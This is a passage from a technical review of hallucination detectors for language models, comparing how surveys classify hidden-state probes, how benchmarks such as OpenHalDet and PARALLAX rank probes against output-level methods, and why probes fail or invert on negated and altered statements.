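Calling token probability "internal" can mislead readers in two ways. Those who have found token probabilities weak may conclude that a model's internal states have little to offer, without having examined a hidden state. Others may assume that probes, like uncertainty methods, rely on a link between hallucination and the model's uncertainty. Huang and colleagues explain that uncertainty methods start from this premise. These methods therefore miss confident errors. A probe trained on truth labels might miss them too, but its training doesn't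 assume that confident answers are correct.

The other surveys use the phrase more broadly. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* includes hidden states, the values of single neurons, attention patterns and token probabilities in the internal information available from a white-box model. It also puts semantic entropy in the white-box group, even though the simplest variant needs only text. SelfCheckGPT, which like semantic entropy asks a question several times and compares the answers, is in the black-box group. The survey therefore separates two methods that many people would consider alternatives, and groups semantic entropy with classifiers that it has little in common with.

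### One family under several headings

The scattering is easiest to see in Alansari and Luqman's survey because it covers the most methods. The table below lists eight detectors from the survey that use a model's internal computation.

| Method | Category in the survey | What it uses | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluShift | Uncertainty | Hidden states, attention | Not stated |
| HaluNet | Uncertainty | Hidden states, token probabilities, entropy | Not stated, but it is a trained network |
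| Uncertainty heads | Uncertainty | Attention, token probabilities | Annotated hallucinations |
| Gradient method | Embedding | Embeddings, gradients | Not stated, but it is a trained network |
| PRISM | Learning | Hidden states, with a special prompt | Labelled examples |
| HaluGNN | Learning | Hidden states, attention | A small labelled set |
| Truthfulness separator vector | Learning | Hidden states | A small labelled set and estimated labels |
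| MIND | Learning | Hidden states | Automatic labels from Wikipedia |

The boundary between uncertainty methods and learning methods is thin. HaluNet and HaluGNN fall on different sides of it, though both train a network to recognize hallucinations from hidden states plus other signals. HaluNet passes a token's hidden state, probability and entropy through separate branches of a small network, which learns how much weight to give each. HaluGNN turns a question and its answer into a graph, with each token's hidden state as a node and the attention between tokens as the connections, and a network then classifies the graph. HaluNet is classed as an uncertainty method because it adds probability and entropy, and HaluGNN as a learning method because it adds attention.

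The truthfulness separator vector is grouped with MIND, but unlike an ordinary probe, it is added to the model's activations while the model runs, to move true and hallucinated answers further apart. The vector is trained first on a small set of labelled answers, then also on unlabelled answers whose labels were assigned with high confidence. The language model's own weights don't change.

Alansari and Luqman define learning-based detection as training a model, on annotated or approximate labels, to classify outputs as hallucinated or factual. By that definition, HaluNet and the uncertainty heads are also learning-based. So is HalluZig, which they list under uncertainty although it trains a supervised classifier on how attention patterns change from layer to layer. They also mention a "spectral" subtype in the section on embedding methods but don't describe it, and they put LapEigvals, which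 computes spectral features of attention maps, under uncertainty.

These categories can mislead someone choosing a detection method, because Alansari and Luqman discuss strengths and weaknesses category by category. In their introduction, they recommend uncertainty methods as a way to avoid the need for labelled data, since these rely on "model confidence rather than external labeled datasets". A hospital with no labelled examples might therefore choose uncertainty heads from that category, although these are trained on annotated hallucinations. It could miss this requirement because the survey discusses the need for labels under learning methods.

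SAPLMA was much less accurate at the last layer than at its best one, so anyone who builds a probe needs to know that the choice of layer matters. Alansari and Luqman warn of this in their discussion of embedding methods, where they attribute the problem to "reliance on internal model states". Yet the first examples in that category, LaBSE and LASER, are separate programs that turn sentences into vectors, and the survey describes them as external. The warning would have been more useful in the discussion of MIND or PRISM.

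Part of the confusion comes from the word "embedding", which can mean either a vector that a separate program computes for a sentence or a token's hidden state inside the monitored model. Alansari and Luqman use the first sense for LaBSE and the second for MIND, whose input they call contextualized token embeddings. Of the two, only the second kind of embedding requires access to the monitored model.

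Their detection section mentions neither SAPLMA nor contrast-consistent search. It covers more elaborate probes, such as a graph network over hidden states, but omits the plain classifier that would show whether the added complexity is worthwhile. It also reports that PRISM beat "previous internal-state" baselines without identifying them.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* separates detection from mitigation, its term for reducing hallucinations. It puts *Inference-Time Intervention* under mitigation, which is reasonable given the method's aim, but someone looking for detectors won't learn that the method relies on probes. Orgad and colleagues' work on detecting errors is also under mitigation, which is harder to understand. The survey cites it in its passages on fine-tuning and on editing activations, mainly for the point that generalization is difficult.

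Lamba and colleagues separate methods by stage, but hidden-state methods don't divide that way. They put "model internal state analysis" under training, together with tests of attention and of activations in each layer, and put mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's parts produce its output, under inference. Both are applied to the same layers of the same finished model. Lamba and colleagues place internal state analysis under training because such signals reflect what the model learned there. This is equally true of token probabilities, yet they list token entropy under both stages. A probe is used when the model is answering a question, so the label "training-related" could easily make readers think that only a model's developer can use internal state analysis.

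The two kinds of method differ in whether they alter the model's computation, not in the stage they belong to. The interpretability methods that Lamba and colleagues list include activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run, and ablation, which switches off parts of the network. If the answer changes, the altered part helped to cause it. A probe leaves the model unchanged and looks for a pattern that correlates with the labels. A survey could divide the family this way to show readers what kind of evidence each method gives.

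The training group also includes a test that is easy to confuse with a probe. For each layer, it computes the mean activation μ and the standard deviation σ over all the neurons, and flags any neuron i whose activation satisfies

a_i > μ + kσ

where k sets how strict the test is. Take a layer of 4,096 neurons whose activations follow a normal distribution. With k = 3, about 0.13% of them will pass the threshold by chance, so the test will flag five or six neurons for almost any statement, true or false. Lamba and colleagues present the test as a way to find the layers where unreliable reasoning builds up. But the calculation doesn't involve a truth label at any point, so someone would still have to show that the flagged neurons have anything to do with errors. A probe at least starts from examples of errors.

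### Descriptions that don't match the methods

Surveys usually summarize each method in a sentence or two, so they leave out details. Some of the summaries describe a different method from the one in the original paper.

Lamba and colleagues cite SAPLMA for the idea that constantly over-active neurons can be a sign of distorted concepts and confident false answers. In that paper, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on whole hidden states rather than looking for over-active neurons. A reader couldn't tell from the survey that the paper contains a working detector, or that the detector needs labels. Lamba and colleagues also cite *Inference-Time Intervention* for "reinforcement based adjustments", which suggests reinforcement learning, but Li, Patel and colleagues shifted activations in a direction chosen with the help of probes.

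Some of the citations also look misplaced. Lamba and colleagues cite a paper on visual representation learning to support their account of attention analysis. They cite a paper on contrastive learning for conversations to support the layer-by-layer test above, and again later as a way to reduce hallucinations. In their table of remedies, an entry on controlling activations to raise truthfulness cites Self-Checker, a fact-checking system. The description fits *Inference-Time Intervention* much better, and that paper is two places earlier in the reference list.

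Lamba and colleagues also selected papers narrowly. They started with 157 candidates, kept 112 after reading titles and abstracts, dropped 58 because they couldn't get the full text, and ended with 30. Their listed search terms are about hallucination, factual inconsistency and reliability, whereas papers on probes often have titles about truth or knowledge, such as *The Geometry of Truth* and *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. This may be why contrast-consistent search isn't in their references. They conclude that most detection methods check outputs and that the field needs more work on internal causes. They may be right about causes, but they can't judge how much work exists on hidden states from a search that misses much of it.

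*Loki's Dance of Illusions* describes hidden-state methods more often and gets several of them partly wrong. Its account of *INSIDE* focuses on unusually high or low neuron values near the end of the network, which can make a model overconfident. Cutting off these values is only a minor part of Chen and colleagues' method, and the account omits their main contribution, EigenScore. The survey's mitigation section later describes *INSIDE* as a way of suppressing overconfident layers.

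The survey misdescribes Ji and colleagues' paper more seriously. It groups the paper with methods that feed logits, the raw scores a model turns into token probabilities, into a neural network. But the paper has "internal states" in its title and its method uses hidden states, so this reverses the confusion in Huang and colleagues' heading. Readers with access only to token probabilities might wrongly think they could use the method.

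*Loki's Dance of Illusions* describes its remaining hidden-state classifiers accurately but does not say where their training labels came from. It describes MIND as a neural network that classifies a model's embeddings, and a 2024 probe by Zhang, Yao and colleagues as a method that analyzes hidden layers to assess factual consistency. The two look interchangeable without the label information, but MIND learned from names in Wikipedia articles, while the title of Zhang, Yao and colleagues' paper refers to "offline consistency checking", which suggests a different training signal. Alansari and Luqman describe MIND more fully, mentioning both its automatic labels and its use of the last token in the last layer, which agrees with Su and colleagues' own account.

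The survey also applies its access categories inconsistently. It defines black-box methods as those that use only a model's inputs and outputs, but its black-box group includes one that examines how much information is missing at particular layers when a question has no answer, which requires access to those layers.

Surveys sometimes disagree about the same method. Lookback Lens measures how much a model attends to the text it was given and how much to its own output so far. Alansari and Luqman call it unsupervised and say it needs no labelled data, while *Loki's Dance of Illusions* describes it as using attention maps to classify hallucinations. A classifier usually has to learn from labelled examples, so it would be wise to check how Lookback Lens was trained before choosing it as a label-free method. The surveys also differ on a graph-based detector by Nonkes and colleagues. Alansari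 and Luqman describe each node of the graph as a generated sentence, while *Loki's Dance of Illusions* refers to relationships between tokens and lists the method as white-box. If the nodes are sentences, a separate program might be able to compute their vectors, so the method wouldn't necessarily need access to the model.

These errors are harder to spot than omissions. Someone who knows about SAPLMA will notice if a survey leaves it out, but a newcomer who reads that it is a study of over-active neurons has no reason to doubt it. The surveys are still useful as lists of papers, but their one-line descriptions are less reliable about which numbers a probe takes as input and where its labels came from, which matter most when choosing a probe.

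### The schemes side by side

| Survey | Date | Detection categories | Where hidden-state methods sit | Hidden-state papers in the detection section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | Factual errors (fact-checking, uncertainty); departures from a source or instruction | No heading; "LLM internal states" means token probability and entropy | None under factual errors |
| *Loki's Dance of Illusions* | 2025 | White-box; black-box | White-box, with attention and token-probability methods; one layer-based method under black-box | MIND; Zhang, Yao and colleagues' probe; *INSIDE*; Ji and colleagues (as a logit method) |
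| Alansari and Luqman | 2025, later revised | Retrieval; uncertainty; embedding; learning; self-consistency | Mainly uncertainty and learning | HalluShift; HaluNet; PRISM; HaluGNN; truthfulness separator vector; MIND |
| Cossio | August 2025 | Benchmarks; metrics | No heading | None in the headings |
| Lamba and colleagues | August 2026 | Data; training; inference | "Model internal state analysis" under training; mechanistic interpretability under inference | SAPLMA (as a study of over-active neurons) |

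## Do probes beat output-level methods in a fair comparison?

Readers of surveys often compare detectors using a table of published scores. Alansari and Luqman's table lists more than thirty methods, with a column for each of ten datasets. HaMI, which classifies an answer from the vectors of its most suspicious tokens, has an AUROC of 0.903 on TriviaQA. LapEigvals, which uses patterns of attention, has 0.889. A reader might conclude that HaMI is slightly better.

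But the two scores come from different papers, and the table doesn't give the language model, the split between training and test data, or the source of the labels. Switching the language model alone can change a score by more than 0.014. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues found that plain token probability had an AUROC of 0.910 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.757 with Qwen3-8B. In the survey's table, this untrained method would rank above both HaMI and LapEigvals with the first score and far below them with the second.

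Some cells in the table, marked with a symbol, contain F1 or accuracy instead of AUROC. These numbers aren't on the same scale. Suppose half of the answers in a dataset are hallucinations and a detector flags every answer. Its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing, but its F1 is 0.67, because it catches every hallucination and half of the answers it flags are hallucinations.

The original papers tested their methods in very different settings. According to Li and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT was originally tested on biographies written by GPT-3, and contrast-consistent search on tasks such as classifying film reviews. Comparing these methods requires running them on the same answers.

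### One protocol for all detectors

OpenHalDet does this for 17 datasets. Each language model writes its own answers, and every detector scores the same answers against the same labels. Li and colleagues use 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. These are the average AUROCs over all the datasets:

| Model | Black-box average | Grey-box average | White-box average | Best output-level method | Best hidden-state method |
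|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.69 | MIND, 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | Token probability, 0.73 | SAPLMA, 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Asking whether the answer is true, 0.72 | SAPLMA, 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | Asking whether the answer is true, 0.71 | MIND, 0.76 |

On each of the four models, the best hidden-state method beats the best output-level method by 0.04 to 0.06 AUROC. White-box methods show little advantage on average because the average combines strong and weak methods. SAPLMA and MIND have overall scores between 0.73 and 0.78, while contrast-consistent search, HaloScope and the ICR Probe score between 0.57 and 0.61.

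The lead of hidden-state methods over output-level methods depends on the task. It is largest, at 8 to 18 points, when the model must choose a software tool and write the command that calls it. On RAGTruth, where the model answers from retrieved documents, the lead is 7 to 9 points. In mathematics, hidden-state methods lead on the two Llama models and output-level methods lead on the two Qwen models. In code generation, the best methods of each kind are within two points of each other on every model. No detector reaches 0.70 on summaries of news articles.

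However, SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM learn from labelled answers in each dataset's training split, while the output-level methods are not trained. A trained detector can learn which topics the model often gets wrong, or which forms of answer tend to be false. The probes' lead could therefore come from the hidden states, the labels, or both.

### Clues in the test material

A shared protocol also doesn't make a comparison fair if the test material contains clues to the labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests six datasets for such clues. It evaluates 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on eleven other models.

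In four of the datasets, the prompt includes both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. If the hallucinated answers tend to be worded differently, a probe can learn the wording and score well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that doesn't use a language model. It converts the hallucinated answer and the reference answer into word counts, gives rare words more weight, and calculates how similar the two are. A detector in real use would have no reference answer to compare, but the control is still relevant here because the prompts give the probes access to that answer too.

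These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed themselves.

| Dataset | Both answers in the prompt? | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | Token probability | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Legal cases | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
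| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| RAGTruth | No | not applicable | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

DRIFT scores 0.96 on HaluEval, but the control scores 0.98 using only the wording. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model answer the HaluEval questions freely, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the way benchmarks are built explains much of the field's reported progress. Their results support this for DRIFT and a few other methods, but the case is weaker for many published detectors. MIND, HaloScope and three others scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on HaluEval even with both answers in the prompt. If these methods can't use the clues in the prompt, those clues don't explain their high published scores. Differences in implementation might explain them. For example, MIND's inventors trained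 it on names in Wikipedia articles, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on labels derived from entropy.

SAPLMA and DRIFT perform best. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, both average 0.88 over the twelve models, while SelfCheckGPT averages 0.56. The evidence from TruthfulQA is less convincing because SAPLMA averages 0.71 and DRIFT 0.67, both close to the 0.69 scored by the text control, which is the same for every model.

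DRIFT averages the hidden states over the answer at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the network, and gives a linear classifier the differences between each pair of layers. Concatenating the hidden states instead works about as well. Like DRIFT, SAPLMA is trained with supervision on hidden states from the upper part of the network, but it uses only one layer and one token, so the elaborate design doesn't seem to be what makes these probes work.

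Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained a linear classifier on a few statistics of the token probabilities, such as their average and minimum. This helps separate the effect of training from the effect of using hidden states. On HaluBench the classifier scored 0.76, compared with 0.56 for the untrained average and 0.91 for the probes. On TruthfulQA the three scores were 0.62, 0.51 and 0.75. On both benchmarks, the classifier closed about half of the gap between the untrained average and the probes.

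The details of *PARALLAX* need some caution because some of its numbers are inconsistent. In the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but in the main table one scores 0.39 and another 0.78. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in that table and 0.89 in a later check. The text control scores about 0.50 on HaluBench in a diagram but 0.77 in the table. The stated gap of 0.144 between DRIFT and the control fits the higher figure. If that figure is right, HaluBench also has clues in its wording.

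### Training both sides

Li, Ma and Wang asked how much hidden states add when a detector already makes good use of the output. They first trained a baseline on everything available without hidden states, then added a probe's score and measured the change:

gain = AUROC(output information + hidden states) − AUROC(output information)

The baseline has five parts, which cover the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement among samples. Li, Ma and Wang fitted a logistic regression to each part and another to combine the five scores. The second version adds a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states 70% of the way through the model. Both versions use the same training and test data.

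They tested two models on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue code. A response counts as wrong if it contains a code that doesn't exist. The other task uses multiple-choice questions. For these, the scores below are from the version of the baseline that includes both the chosen option and the model's full response:

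| Task | Model | Output information | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Open-ended | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to a fair comparison because it trains the probe and the output baseline on the same labels. The baseline beats the probe on the open-ended task, and the probe narrowly beats the baseline on multiple choice. The gains of about 0.004 and 0.039 in the abstract are for Llama. Qwen's gain on the open-ended task reached 0.0043 only after Li, Ma and Wang changed how they extracted the hidden states.

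A probe can do well alone but add little to a baseline if both catch the same errors. Suppose a model makes ten errors, and the baseline catches nine of them while the probe catches eight of those same nine. Adding the probe to the baseline would catch no further errors. A much weaker probe that caught only the tenth error would be a more useful addition.

In the open-ended task, the code almost determines the label. A nonexistent code is nonexistent in both the training and test data, and the main split allows the same codes to appear in both. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the codes reached 0.983, which leaves very little for hidden states to add. When Li, Ma and Wang improved the probe, its AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose by less than 0.003.

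The gain on the open-ended task is small partly because the baseline left little room for improvement. Llama's baseline was 0.0288 short of a perfect score on that task, and the probe closed 14% of the gap. On multiple choice, the baseline was 0.2311 short, and the probe closed 17%. For Qwen, the probe closed 14% of the gap on the open-ended task and 16% on multiple choice. By this measure, hidden states were about equally useful on both tasks, even though the raw gains differ by a factor of ten or more.

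The gain also depends on the strength of the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice on the multiple-choice questions. When the baseline used only the text of the chosen option and left out the explanation, the gain was 0.0596, about 50% larger than in the table. Removing the token probabilities and repeated samples also increased the gain, although the combined detector became worse. A paper that compares a probe with a single weak signal can therefore make hidden states look more useful than they are.

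The study's limits could favour either side. Both tasks are in one field, and Li, Ma and Wang say they can't tell from their data how the detectors would do on unseen codes. A baseline that had memorized invented codes would probably do much worse on those. The probe is a simple linear classifier, but alternatives mostly made little difference on the open-ended task and reduced the gain on multiple choice.

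### Confident errors and cost

The best argument for probes is that they might catch errors that a model makes with confidence. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In it, Lingshu-32B, a vision-language model (VLM), answered a question about an image of the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine. It answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples and gave the correct answer in only two. SelfCheckGPT, which scores disagreement between samples from 0 to 1, gave a score of 0.105 and so rated the wrong answer as safe.

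Token probability has the same weakness. The benchmark compares eight output-level methods with one hidden-state method, ReXTrust, on 4,392 questions about endoscopy images. ReXTrust had the highest AUROC on all five models, between 0.80 and 0.93. It beat the best alternative by 9.5 to 33.5 points, averaging 19.5.

Confident errors can explain only part of this lead. On MedGemma-4B, 15.3% of the hallucinated answers had at least 80% agreement among the samples. Each hallucinated answer has equal weight in the AUROC, so a detector that misses all of these loses at most 15.3 points. ReXTrust's lead on that model was 33.5 points. The cecum example shows that sampling can miss such an error, but it doesn't show whether ReXTrust would catch it.

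Training is a likely reason for the rest. ReXTrust was trained on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model, from the same dataset as the test questions, while the other methods had no training. The labels came from GREEN, an automatic grader developed for radiology reports, and Lawal and colleagues counted any answer below its top score as a hallucination. ReXTrust could therefore have learned to predict some of GREEN's mistakes as well as real errors. Short answers may also have put the sampling methods at a disadvantage. Lingshu-32B's answers averaged about three words, which leaves little room for samples to differ.

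Probes have a clearer advantage in computing time. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT needs about ten minutes of processor time per prompt on a 70-billion-parameter model, because it generates ten additional answers. SAPLMA needs about a tenth of a second once the hidden states are available. Token probability takes as little computation as a probe, but SAPLMA's average in OpenHalDet is 5 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. However, Lawal and colleagues point out that white-box methods require separate training data for each model.

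### Why the benchmarks disagree

OpenHalDet and *PARALLAX* both favour SAPLMA overall, but their scores differ sharply on some datasets. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA scores 0.46 in *PARALLAX* and between 0.70 and 0.78 in OpenHalDet. On HaluEval, it scores 0.54 in *PARALLAX* and 0.80 in a separate OpenHalDet run. Both HaluEval scores are for Llama-3.3-70B, so model size can't explain the gap.

One possible reason is that OpenHalDet's probes use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. *PARALLAX* takes its RAGTruth labels from expert annotations of answers already in the dataset, so Llama-3.3-70B was probably processing other models' text, and its hidden states may contain less information about errors it didn't make. This may not be the full explanation, since Obeso and colleagues found that probes can detect hallucinations in other models' text.

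The labels also come from different sources. Human experts judged the RAGTruth answers in *PARALLAX*, while GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in OpenHalDet. If GPT-4o-mini tends to mark certain kinds of wording as false, a probe trained on its labels can learn that tendency and score higher on the test as a result. Untrained methods can't benefit in this way.

The benchmarks also seem to treat scores below chance differently. *PARALLAX* reports AUROCs as low as 0.27, but none of OpenHalDet's is below 0.50. Li and colleagues say they apply a common rule for the direction of scores, which may reverse the scores of a detector that ranks answers the wrong way round. This would make weak detectors look a little better than they are, though it wouldn't raise the results for SAPLMA or MIND much.

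The number of labelled examples could matter too. *PARALLAX* used only 500 examples from RAGTruth, 400 of them for training, while each hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers. With so few examples, a probe can easily fit accidental patterns. But the probes did well on HaluBench with the same number of examples, so a shortage of data can't be the only problem.

OpenHalDet's efficiency measurements used four datasets with at most 100 examples each, which left about 60 for training. The SAPLMA probe's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.73 on the full versions of the same datasets. An entropy method that needs repeated samples but no training scored 0.82, up from 0.70 on the full data. With only about 20 test examples per dataset, these averages are too noisy to rank the methods, but they suggest that someone with a few dozen labelled answers shouldn't count on the probe's usual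 lead.

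## How badly do probes fail on data they were not trained on?

Most of the scores so far come from probes that researchers trained and tested on the same kind of data. A detector in use will be run on other kinds too, and most studies find that probes do worse on them. But the studies use the word "failure" for three outcomes with different consequences. The AUROC may fall but stay above 0.5, and the probe is still of some use. It may fall to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Or it may fall well below 0.5, which means the probe has inverted and tends to give false statements higher truth scores than true ones.

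Inversion does the most harm to users who don't know about it, because they will trust the wrong answers. Users who notice it can reverse the scores, which turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but they need labelled examples of the new data to notice it. An overall score can also hide inversion. If a probe ranks half of a test set perfectly and the other half perfectly backwards, with scores of the same size, the AUROC for the whole set is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

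### Adding the word "not"

Negating a statement is one of the smallest ways to change it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt SAPLMA on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on negated versions of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

They first trained the probes on affirmative sentences about other topics. They then trained new probes on a larger set, which also included the affirmative sentences about the test topic and some negated sentences about a different topic. These are the accuracies at three layers:

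| Test sentences | Training set | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | Other topics | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts | Larger set | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | Other topics | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies | Other topics | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies | Larger set | 57% | 63% | 60% |

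About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing would give roughly 50%. Five of the six results for probes trained on other topics are below that. The 37% accuracy on negated facts is a partial inversion, since a complete one would turn 82% into 18%. The larger training set removed the inversion but left accuracy far below that for affirmative sentences. This is a poor result, because the training data already included the same facts in affirmative form and several hundred negated sentences.

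Contrast-consistent search did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of a sentence and its negation. Its accuracy was between 50%, the lowest score possible under this method, and 57%, even though the training loss was close to zero. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. It had learned to detect negation, which is enough to keep both terms of the loss low. Burns and colleagues had included a step to prevent this, subtracting each group's average, but it didn't work here.

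The method found the wrong feature even though the training and test sentences were of the same kind, so this isn't really a failure to transfer. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue, on conceptual grounds, that better training data wouldn't settle whether such probes measure a model's beliefs.

### How a probe comes to invert

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain the failure on negated sentences. They found that true and false statements separate along one direction in hidden-state space when the statements are affirmative, and along a different one when they are negated. Two underlying directions can account for both. One corresponds to truth in general, and the other reverses when the statement contains a negation. In simplified form, the hidden state of a statement is

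h = t·a + t·p·b

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and a and b are perpendicular vectors. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" is true and affirmative, so its hidden state is a + b. "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" is false and negated, so its hidden state is −a + b.

Suppose a researcher trains a mass-mean probe only on affirmative statements. The true ones average a + b and the false ones −(a + b), so the probe's direction is a + b, apart from a constant factor. A negated statement has the hidden state t(a − b), and the probe gives it the score

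(a + b)·t(a − b) = t(|a|² − |b|²)

If a is longer than b, true negated statements still get the higher scores, but the gap is smaller than for affirmative statements. If the two vectors are equally long, every negated statement scores 0. If b is longer, the probe inverts. Real hidden states also vary for other reasons, which can be represented by adding random noise. With a standard deviation of 2 for the noise in each number, the AUROCs are:

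| Length of a | Length of b | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 | Lower, but above chance |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Chance |
| 2 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.16 | Inversion |

The score on affirmative statements rises as the score on negated ones falls, because a longer b makes affirmative statements easier to separate. A good score on the training data therefore doesn't indicate that a probe will transfer, and the layer with the best training score could even be the one that transfers worst.

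In the same model, negation needn't destroy any information. Negated statements separate along a − b just as well as affirmative ones do along a + b, so a probe trained on negated statements from the start should work. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a SAPLMA-style network this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that negation didn't reduce its AUROC. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement would cancel b and leave only a.

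Bürger and colleagues found the two-direction pattern in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. This explanation may be incomplete, since p could stand for any property that is constant in the training data. If every training sentence is in English, for example, a probe could learn a direction that reverses in French. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepts that the general truth direction could be a combination of other features, because nobody can test every possible change in the data.

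### The layer and the model

The lengths of a and b vary even within one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well to negated statements.

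Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, the share is about 0.38 for the direction that depends on negation (b) and about 0.1 for the general direction (a). In the simplified model, the shares are proportional to the squared lengths, so b would be about twice as long as a, and the formula predicts inversion. At layer 12, both shares are about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction has the larger share, and the formula predicts that the probe will transfer. The fit is only rough because more than half of the variation at layer 7 lies outside the simplified model.

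Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of how it represents truth. Their results also show that testing only affirmative statements is a poor way to choose a layer. Probes at layers 6 and 20 would score about equally high on such a test, but the layer 6 probe misclassifies nearly every negated statement.

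In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues attribute failures on negation to the language model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

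The trend is clear, but the measure is coarse. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so 0.51 counts as much as 1.0, and a failed topic could be at chance or inverted. They also used only one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 in all the smaller models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions to be equally strong, so small differences between topics could decide whether a probe transfers. A later layer might have worked on more topics. For Llama-2-7B, the method for choosing the layer gave a clear peak on only one of the six topics. Some of the apparent effect of capability could therefore come from the choice of layer.

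As a control, they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. The probes' AUROCs on statements about animals were then between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The separation between true and false statements therefore comes from the model's training, not from the probe alone.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues altered statements in ways that mostly preserve their meaning. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

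Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the text to find out whether true and false statements remain separable inside the model. Unlike the negation experiments above, theirs therefore doesn't measure transfer directly. A probe trained on clean text would probably do worse on the altered text than the probes they trained on it, so their results likely overstate how well a detector would work on such text in practice.

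To compare the alterations, they measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen between four equally likely tokens each time. Higher perplexity means less familiar text.

On the original true-or-false sentences, a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True) all reached AUROCs of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All three became less accurate as perplexity rose, and P(True) lost accuracy fastest. P(True) uses only the model's output probabilities, so this sensitivity isn't limited to methods that read hidden states. Translation was an exception, because it hardly changed perplexity but reduced the neural network's AUROC more than the other alterations would suggest.

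The effect also varied by subject. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the sociology probe was accurate and stayed accurate after the alterations. The probe for high-school world history was accurate on the original questions, but its accuracy fell sharply on the altered ones. The decline was no smaller when the test included only questions the model answers correctly.

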